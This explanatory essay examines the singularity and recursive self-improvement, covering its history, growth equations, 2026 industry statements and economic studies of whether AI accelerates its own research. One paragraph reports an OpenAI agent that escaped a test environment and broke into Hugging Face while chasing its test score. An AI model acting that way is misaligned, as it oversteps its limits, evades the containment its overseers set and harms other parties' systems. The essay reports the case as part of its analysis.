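# The technological singularity: would machines that design machines make human labour and resources redundant?

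## What the singularity claim says and where it came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes so fast that people can no longer predict or control it. In most versions of the idea, an AI system becomes good enough at engineering to design and build a better successor, the successor does the same, and so on. This process is called recursive self-improvement. On this view, it would cause a runaway rise in machine ability, called an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers notes that people now often use "singularity" to mean the explosion itself, which is one reason arguments about the word tend to make little progress.

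People often attach a stronger claim to the idea. If machines can design and build machines, the claim goes, then nobody will need human labour or the skills and industry that people supply, and machines will end up competing with people for energy, land and materials. It helps to take this as a chain of five links:

1. Design: machines can do the work of designing machines.
2. Feedback: better designers produce still better designers, and each round takes less time than the one before.
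3. Production: the process extends from designs to physical things, so that machines also mine, smelt, assemble and repair.
4. Work: human work loses its economic value.
5. Resources: machines and people then need the same physical resources, and there is not enough for both.

These are separate claims, and any of them could fail while the ones before it hold. A program might design an excellent chip that still takes years to reach the market, because people have to build the factory. Self-improvement might run for a few rounds and then stall. Someone who thinks each link 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should think the whole chain only about 33 per cent likely. (The 80 per cent is arbitrary, but the arithmetic is a fair warning against finding the whole story plausible because each step is.)

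The word "resources" here covers two things. The first is what people bring to production, meaning their skills and the industry they run, which machines could make unnecessary. The second is energy, land and materials, which machines cannot make redundant because even a factory without workers uses electricity, copper and land. Machines could make these physical resources abundant by finding cheaper ways to extract and use them, or their own demand could outrun the supply, and people would then have to compete for what they now buy easily.

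Redundancy and competition are different predictions, though people often treat them as one. Machines could take over all paid work in a world with energy to spare, and the pressing question would then be who owns the machines. Data centres could also push up the price of electricity while nearly everyone still has a job. If one of these happened, that would be only weak evidence for the other.

### From von Neumann's remark to Vinge's essay

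The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Many people trace the idea to this essay, but Vinge had been using the term for about a decade by then, and the idea is older still.

The word "singularity" has been applied to technological progress since at least the 1950s. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology. He wrote that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not go on. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at x = 0. Ulam was summarising the conversation, although later writers usually treat the line as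 von Neumann's own. He did not date the conversation, make clear which of them chose the word, or mention machines that design machines.

Von Neumann did come close to that mechanism in other work. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the dangers of AI, quotes lectures from 1949 in which von Neumann argued that automata, or self-operating machines, have a critical size. Below it, an automaton can build only automata simpler than itself. Above it the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing more complex and more capable ones. (Fear of replacement by machines is older again: the novelist Samuel Butler was writing about it in 1863.)

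The statistician I. J. Good seems to have been the first to link machines that design better machines to the end of human work. In a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) imagined a machine that cost perhaps $100 million and could design a better one. He thought an "explosion" would clearly follow, in which machines would take on every problem in science and technology and nobody would need to work any more. The result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the situation, so he thought it most important to give them the aim of serving people.

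Good also expected the change to be abrupt. He guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size, so people would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He thought this would more likely than not happen within a century. If it did, his forecast was 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which puts the date between 1972 and 1989.

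In a single sentence of this passage, Good went from machines that solve scientific problems to people who need not work, without saying who would run the mines or lay the cables. Three years later, he gave a little more detail in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He expected the main machines to design "low-grade robots", whose bodies would take instructions by constant communication from brains housed in the main machines. The robots would be efficient enough to cause unemployment. He also foresaw pressure from overpopulation because disease would be eliminated, but did not suggest that the machines themselves would take up the room. He now guessed the date would be 1978.

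The best-known statement came next, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

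This argument gives a reason to think that human research would become unnecessary, but it doesn't settle whether physical work such as plumbing would. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity is, by definition, better than they are at designing machines. The open question is whether improvements come easily enough for the process to speed up.

Predictions of conflict entered the literature more slowly. By 1970 Good was writing of a future in which "men became redundant and ultimately extinct". Muehlhauser quotes this phrase and a similar one that Julius Lukasiewicz wrote in 1974. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that machines would have "enormous advantages in competitive situations" even if they were only as clever as people, so his argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion.

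Vinge supplied the name. The earliest example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is a short piece he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. It compared the coming of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole. In a 2001 interview reprinted in the same entry, he remembered first saying "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the *Omni* piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

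Vinge's 1993 essay, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, is the fullest early version of the claim. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that wake up along with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He credited Good and Ulam's anecdote about von Neumann, but thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would only get a glut of technical riches.

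He expected automation to reach higher and higher-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to a shrinking elite, until the old predictions of "true technological unemployment" finally came true. He was much less definite about what would follow, and listed human extinction as one possibility among several. If he was wrong, he expected computer hardware to stop improving early in the 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work that further progress required. This prediction is useful because it shows that the rest of his argument depends on automating design, and it gives people a way to tell if that has failed.

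### Three meanings of one word

By the 2000s, writers were using "singularity" to mean different things. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, sorted these meanings into three schools and distinguished each school's modest core claim from its strong one.

He put Ray Kurzweil under the heading of accelerating change. Kurzweil, an inventor, proposed a "law of accelerating returns" that treats evolution and technology as one accelerating process. The core claim is that technological change brings about faster change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In its strong form, the claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which forecasters can use to date future inventions fairly precisely.

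Vinge's view has been called the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing is visible from outside. On this view, the singularity is a limit to prediction. Minds better than human ones will make the future far stranger than gadgets alone could. In the strong form of this view, the future after the singularity is completely unpredictable, since anyone who could foresee what a superhuman mind will do would have to be at least as clever.

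The intelligence explosion is the view of Good and Yudkowsky. It holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement led to an average of 0.9 further ones, the process would die out after about ten improvements in all, whereas at 1.1 it would grow until something outside it, such as a physical limit, stopped it.

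Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. For example, a forecast that extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of AI more capable than people, contradicts the strong event-horizon view that nobody can forecast past that point. It also contradicts the strong explosion view that progress would depart from the old trend as soon as machines were doing the research.

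The argument seems right as far as it goes, and it bears on the claim about labour and resources, which is itself a forecast about life after machines overtake people. Anyone who holds that nothing about that period is predictable has no more reason to expect mass redundancy than full employment. But the strong event-horizon view looks overstated. A weak chess player cannot predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, but can predict with some confidence who will win. Similarly, it may be possible to say something about wages or the price of land without knowing what a superhuman engineer would invent.

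### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

Writers on the singularity often use the word "exponential" where they seem to mean something faster. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the last and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-curve starts out looking exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. For a quantity *x*, the yearly increase is proportional to *x* in the exponential case, to *x*² in the hyperbolic case, and to *x*(1 − *x*/*C*) for an S-curve with ceiling *C*.

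The table shows the growth of an imaginary quantity that starts at 1. The exponential version doubles every ten years. The hyperbolic version takes 30 years to double for the first time, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so any number of doublings fits within 60 years. The S-curve starts growing at nearly the same rate as the exponential but levels off as it approaches 20.

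| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 4 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 8 | 2 | 5.9 |
| 40 | 16 | 3 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 32 | 6 | 12.5 |
| 59 | 60 | 60 | 15.2 |
| 60 | 64 | infinite | 15.4 |

Only the hyperbolic column contains a singularity in the mathematical sense. Exponential growth can be very fast, but it never reaches infinity at a particular date. Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway", but he described intelligent machines creating more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". The doubling times in that process shrink, so it is closer to the hyperbolic case. No physical quantity reaches infinity, so a hyperbolic formula has to break down before its date arrives, and the dispute is about how much growth happens first.

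The early rows show why it is hard to tell from early data which kind of growth is under way. After ten years the exponential is at 2 and the S-curve is at 1.9, a difference that would be hard to detect in any real measurement. The hyperbolic quantity is the smallest of the three until some time after year 50.

### The declarations of 2026

In 2026 several leaders of AI companies said publicly that the singularity had begun or was close. They did not all mean the same thing by the term, and all of them have a commercial interest in the question.

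Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was the most cautious. According to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, he said in May that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity" and described the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. Both descriptions place the singularity in the future. Elon Musk posted on X in July, "We are in the Singularity", with a link and no explanation.

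Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, used almost the same words on a podcast released on 25 July. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI can now improve itself. Altman spoke more loosely, saying that this was the moment he and others used to talk about at the lunch table without being serious, and that he expected it to be "hugely positive". His June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, was more exact. Shivam points out that Altman wrote there of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said this was different from an AI system updating its own code with complete autonomy. He most likely means an early stage, with people still doing much of the work.

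Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most careful case, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) uses "singularity" to mean a period in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. Clark argued that for half a century countries have employed more and more researchers while getting less from each, and that AI can now add to that labour or replace it. As evidence, he cited AI's part in solving long-standing mathematical problems, designing viruses and drug candidates, and operating laboratory equipment remotely. He also said that AI is contributing to its own development.

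Clark quoted Vinge but defined the singularity less strictly. His definition requires faster progress across science, which fits the accelerating-change meaning, and could be met without any machine that designs its own successor unaided. The case for a singularity in this sense is fairly strong, but it does not show that an intelligence explosion will happen.

Most of the researchers who replied to Altman and Musk that summer had the explosion in mind. TechCentral (2026) reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered "No, and nor does Altman" when asked whether the singularity had arrived. He cited Altman's own timetable, on which AI might not take on a large part of the company's research until March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Neither remark conflicts with what Clark said in October,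 because the three were talking about different events.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less sure that anyone could tell whether the singularity had begun. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him comparing the moment to falling through a black hole's event horizon, where everything seems the same to the person falling. He saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, and said that current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience once in use. He likened working with them to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

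Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, complained that none of the executives had defined the term. That is a fair complaint about Musk, but Clark, who spoke later, did define it. The Week also quotes Marcus's reasons for thinking that the singularity has not arrived under any definition and will not arrive this decade: employers who boast of replacing staff with AI have quietly rehired people, the promised age of abundance has not arrived, and people can still "perfectly well shut this stuff off". The rehiring is evidence about the value of human work but has little bearing on whether AI is improving itself.

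His point about the off switch is weaker than it sounds, because people can switch off a system only if they know what it is doing. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TechCentral notes that OpenAI did not identify the agent as its own until days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. However, the agent was pursuing a test score that people had set for it, and it did not build a successor.

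Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, told TechCentral that the sign to look for is AI materially speeding up the creation of better AI. This test fits Good's original argument better than any of the slogans do. Rosman was not confident that this speed-up had gone far enough to count as the singularity. He also doubted that people would recognise a clear threshold when it came, since much of the evidence would at first be held inside the companies.

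## When better machines would produce better machines faster

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than people can. That conclusion needs a further assumption, because each machine might improve on its designer by less than the one before, or take longer to do it. The series could then approach a limit even though every machine was better than the last.

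Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument in steps so that critics could see which one they had to deny. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that AI will exist within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Each step assumes that nothing, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research, prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities.

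Good's inference supports the move from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers claimed that a machine more intelligent than its creator by some margin can make a successor more intelligent than itself by at least that margin, and that the successor can do the same. This assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. Good relied on a similar assumption without stating it.

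Chalmers saw three ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or it might have little to do with design ability. Or returns might diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. In that case the machines would keep improving for ever, but all the later gains together with the first would come to only about 21 per cent. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives an example from ordinary programming. A program that makes other programs run faster can also work on its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20 per cent and the second by 3 per cent, and after a few more there would be nothing left to gain. (The figures are illustrative.)

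Chalmers answered some of these doubts by weakening the thesis. It needs to hold only for one type of machine that people can build, and for perhaps a hundred steps. He also showed that the argument doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. It works with any ability if having more of it brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it, and programming might be one. An explosion in programming ability would matter to the rest of the world only to the extent that other abilities, such as doing science, rose with it.

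Even the full proportionality thesis does not determine how fast machines improve. If each machine is 10 per cent better than the last and takes a year to build, growth is merely exponential. Chalmers therefore treated a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985, as a separate idea. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) retells Solomonoff's example, in which machines do the research that doubles the speed of computers. Each doubling makes the machine researchers twice as fast, which halves the time to the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, so all of them fit within four years. The time halves only if every doubling needs the same amount of research, and in most fields later doublings need more.

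### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published an equation in 1995 that allows for this, and most recent work on the subject starts from it:

rate of improvement = δ × (research effort)^λ × (existing technology)^(1 − β)

For AI, "existing technology" can mean efficiency, the amount of useful work a given amount of computing power does. The constant δ (delta) only sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If it is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find after the easier ones have been found. If β is zero, a fixed team improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If it is above zero, that percentage falls as the technology advances.

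The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. The percentage growth rate of efficiency is proportional to effort^λ divided by efficiency^β. For that rate to stay steady, effort^λ and efficiency^β must rise by the same factor, so efficiency must double λ/β times for each doubling of effort.

While people do the research, effort depends on how many researchers companies can hire. If machines did all of it, doubling AI's efficiency would also double research effort, because the same computers could run twice as many machine researchers. With a return above 1, doubling effort more than doubles efficiency, which in turn more than doubles effort, so progress speeds up without any new people or computers. With a return below 1, each round yields less than the one before, and progress slows down.

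The table works through three cases in which λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Return to research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 40 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | 1,023 years |

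At a return of 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before it. The total time never exceeds about 41 months, however many doublings there are, so growth is hyperbolic. At a return of 1 growth is exponential, and at 0.5 each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Machines do all the research in every row, which Good thought was enough for an explosion, but a thousandfold improvement takes just over three years at a return of 2 and just over a thousand years at 0.5.

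The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but λ also affects the pace. If λ is 0.5 and the return is still 2, the doublings take about 75 months in total instead of 41.

### From algorithms to capabilities and back

People, machines and experiments all contribute to AI research now, so a realistic model has to include all three. In September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues built such a model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Most of them are economists, and the lead author works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

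The main proposed feedback loop has two links. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, so the same computers can produce a more capable model. More capable models then help researchers find better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. Multiplying the two elasticities gives the strength of the loop. Existing algorithms also directly make the next improvement easier or harder to find.

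Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. In this model, it happens only if the direct effect and the loop add up to more than 1. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of discovery by 0.4 per cent directly and by another 0.5 per cent through more capable models. The total is 0.9, so the percentage growth rate falls as the algorithms improve. If the loop strengthened from 0.5 to 0.7, the total would be 1.1 and the growth rate would rise.

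This test is demanding because it holds computing power fixed. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that better hardware has multiplied computing power per dollar by about 1.5 a year, while spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. On those figures, more than half of recent growth, measured in doublings, came from more and better computers, and an acceleration driven by software alone would have to do without that part.

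The elasticities can also change over time. Suppose training a model has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI reduced that stage's computing needs to zero, the whole process would become twice as efficient, and any further progress would have to come from the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which the condition for acceleration holds for a while and then fails.

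They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could become extremely good at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster or proving theorems. This could speed up AI research even while machines improved slowly at work whose results are harder to judge. Skills might spill over between the two kinds of task, especially if the research led to systems that learn new tasks quickly. But AI research could still accelerate without doing much, at least for some time, to make human work redundant.

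Money creates further loops. More capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more computers and data, which produce more capable models. Davidson and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, worked out a general condition for networks of such loops. Roughly, the condition depends on how much a small gain has multiplied after passing through the whole network, so several loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration may sustain one together. The loops that run through money are slower, since somebody has to make the chips and build the data centres, and Cunningham and colleagues leave them out of their calculation.

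*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that two companies can together sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. Suppose that each gain in one company's research ability leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large there and 0.4 times as large at its rival, and that the rival's gains have the same effects. Alone, each company's gains would shrink with every round, but across the two companies each gain produces 1.1 times as much in the next round. Evidence from a single company could therefore understate how close the industry is to self-sustaining acceleration.

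### Fifteen per cent and nine per cent

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the main loop by multiplying three numbers. The first is the return to research, which they put at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have each roughly tripled every year. The second is how much AI capabilities improve with better algorithms. They estimate that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

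The remaining number is how much each extra point on the index adds to research effort. At a return of 1, progress sustains itself only if doubling efficiency also doubles research effort, so 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, which is about 15 per cent a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching to the newer model made the company's research 15 per cent more productive.

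They estimate that each point actually raises productivity by about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. More recently, engineers at the company said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At 15 per cent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

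The calculation is rough, as its authors say, and some of the errors probably make the loop look stronger than it is. The authors think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the result is about 4 per cent a point. In addition, the survey was about people's own productivity, but research uses computing power as well as labour, so total research effort will have risen by less.

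Other errors could go the opposite way. The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and AI's usefulness in research has probably been rising faster towards the end. The return of 1 is also uncertain because it rests on an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, of a tenfold improvement across the whole process. If that is right and research inputs still only triple, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of 9. But OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power that runs AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research inputs may therefore now be more than tripling each year, which would lower the return and raise the threshold.

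The calculation is some evidence that AI progress was not yet sustaining itself in 2026, but one plausible change to its inputs reverses the answer. Companies could settle much of the question by publishing what they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI as a research worker. There is almost no public data on the last.

### Ideas that get harder to find

One objection to this idea is that research gets harder as a field advances. Bloom and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They also found falling research productivity in agriculture and medicine. Cunningham and colleagues take this work as evidence that a fixed research staff can't sustain steady growth in an ordinary industry, let alone accelerate it.

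This is a strong argument against an explosion driven by a fixed number of people. It is weaker when machines supply the researchers, because ideas can get much harder to find while the return to research stays above 1. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of effort, and chip density doubled about 20 times over the same four decades, which is a return of around 5. (That does not mean chips were close to an explosion, since denser chips did not produce more chip researchers.)

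For AI software, the published estimates are much closer to 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects several, with central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Most of their error ranges include 1. AI research does have diminishing returns, but nobody has measured them well enough to say whether they would stop an acceleration.

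Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves gave a related reason for doubt in a 2011 essay, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that the more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further and the more complicated their theories become. They expected this "complexity brake" to slow the study of human intelligence, which they thought people would have to understand in depth before building a machine to match it.

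The last part now looks wrong, because engineers have built very capable systems by training large networks on data, without a detailed theory of how the brain thinks. But a complexity brake could still apply to AI research itself, as systems become harder to understand and improve. In the growth equation, that would appear as a larger β. The results show little sign of slowing so far. Genewein and colleagues describe a decade of steady gains in algorithmic efficiency, mostly from many small changes. But the number of people and computers working on the problem grew very fast over the same decade, so the steady pace doesn't show that the problem stayed equally hard.

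The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the proportionality thesis more directly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, he finds that Chalmers supported the thesis only briefly, mainly by observing that small differences in design ability can matter a great deal. Thorstad also argues that intelligence has grown much more slowly than hardware. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, and he sees no evidence that computers' intelligence grew by that much.

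The complaint about Chalmers seems fair. He usefully showed that the argument is valid if the thesis is true, but gave little reason to believe the thesis. The comparison with transistors is less convincing, because "33 million times more intelligent" has no agreed meaning. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks roughly linear on the Elo scale that chess players use. But that scale is logarithmic, and the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a player of fixed strength. Whether intelligence has kept up with hardware depends on a similar choice of scale. Whether an explosion happens depends on how much a better machine speeds up the research that leads to the next one, and the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues is better evidence of that than a count of transistors.

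### Computing power, data and judgement

An explosion could also fail because AI research needs something that machine researchers can't supply, most obviously computing power. Researchers test their ideas by training models, and a million machine researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power. They collected estimates of staff, wages, computing power and its price for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, giving 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies respond to such a change by shifting strongly towards computing power, the two inputs are good substitutes, but if the proportions hardly change,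 research requires both.

The elasticity of substitution measures how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it is above 1, they largely can. If it is below 1, computing power becomes a bottleneck, and each extra researcher adds less than the last. An intelligence explosion could then happen only if better algorithms made further discoveries so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would set one off, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

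Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the model. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which would leave an explosion possible. But the most advanced AI models have grown so quickly that an experiment close to their size has become more expensive, even though computing power has become cheaper. When they counted how many such experiments a company could afford, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

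The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always one-third of the amount each company used for training. If the true share changed over time, both results could be wrong. Much therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The best reply to the objection is that better researchers might choose experiments more carefully and learn more from each one. But some improvements only work at large scale. Tadepalli cites a study in which researchers retrained older types of model to see where efficiency gains since 2012 had come from. They accounted for a gain of nearly 7,000 times, but only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. If that holds for future improvements, better algorithms will help much less when nobody is adding computers.

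Data could also run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data, such as cleaner text and better practice problems. Developers may be able to gain from filtering text only once. Practice problems are more promising, because AI can help write them and a computer can mark the answers in subjects like mathematics and programming. It is harder to see how this would work for tasks where a good answer is a matter of opinion or takes years to show its value.

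The third possible bottleneck is human judgement. If AI can write code and run experiments but can't choose which questions are worth asking, progress will be limited by how quickly people can choose them. This bottleneck can disappear as models improve, but the other two can't be removed in the same way, because better judgement does not produce more chips.

### Why efficiency and capability must both improve

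The growth equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, even in work that depends on judgement. Tadepalli points out that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same assumption implies that enough copies of a mediocre AI system could replace a better one.

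Tadepalli's own model, published in October 2026, divides research into many tasks that must all be done. It defines capability as the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much work AI does on them per unit of computing power. Progress in one can't make up for a lack of progress in the other.

Suppose AI can do half the research tasks and becomes almost free to run. Human researchers can all move to the other half, but their labour still limits total output. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far tasks can substitute for one another, unlimited machine labour would raise research output at most about sixfold. If AI instead learns to do more and more tasks without becoming cheaper to run, the same computers have to cover more work, so each task gets less machine labour. An explosion needs AI both to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough and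 to keep multiplying the labour that a fixed stock of computers can supply.

Each condition has its own return, and both returns must be above 1. Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency is 1.07, because the computing power needed for a given performance has fallen about 2.5-fold a year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. The central estimate for capability is 3.45, based on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Both estimates are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws.

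Tadepalli warns against reading that as a 49 per cent probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could make its results too optimistic. It also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing research directions, which may make them too pessimistic. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80 per cent of the draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove about 45 per cent of the uncertainty over whether the conditions hold, more than learning everything else in the calculation would.

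Growth would also look undramatic for a long time if the return were only slightly above 1. If the simple growth equation applies, with a return of 1.07 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, ten doublings take a little over eight years, compared with ten years under exponential growth, and the formula reaches infinity only after about 22 years.

These results and those of Cunningham and colleagues, who found the loop too weak, could both be right. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress sustains itself now, while people still do much of the research, whereas Tadepalli asks whether it eventually would if recent trends in automation and efficiency continued.

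### How long an acceleration could last

In the worked case with a return of 2, the tenth doubling takes about 16 days and the twentieth about 12 hours. Developers would have to design, train and test new systems at that pace, which at some point stops being believable. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time. He proves that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit before that date. For example, if a generation always takes at least a week, this can't happen, however large each improvement is.

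A minimum generation time would still allow very fast growth. Ord considers it quite plausible that progress would speed up while machines take over the research and generation times fall. In this scenario, once generation times can fall no further, growth settles into an exponential much faster than today's and finally levels off near some ceiling. Genewein and colleagues also expect obstacles to turn growth into an S-curve well before any mathematical singularity, but say that nobody knows when those obstacles would start to matter. A temporary acceleration could therefore carry machines far beyond human ability or end soon after it began.

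It might also be hard to tell when the threshold has been crossed. Burtsev compares how much each gain in ability speeds up later research with how much harder that research has become. If the speed-up is larger, gains grow from one generation to the next. This comparison reveals little about the current speed of progress. A company can improve its models very quickly by hiring more people and buying more chips, even if the feedback is weak, while a system that has just crossed the threshold may at first improve no faster than before. Rapid benchmark gains are consistent with either, so the evidence has to come from within the research process, by measuring how much each generation of models speeds up work on the next.

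## How far AI now speeds up its own development

METR has taken the closest look so far at an AI company's research process. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers studied internal data at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR published a redacted version of the findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a list of what the researchers saw, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and spending on AI agents. The researchers also interviewed about 15 staff.

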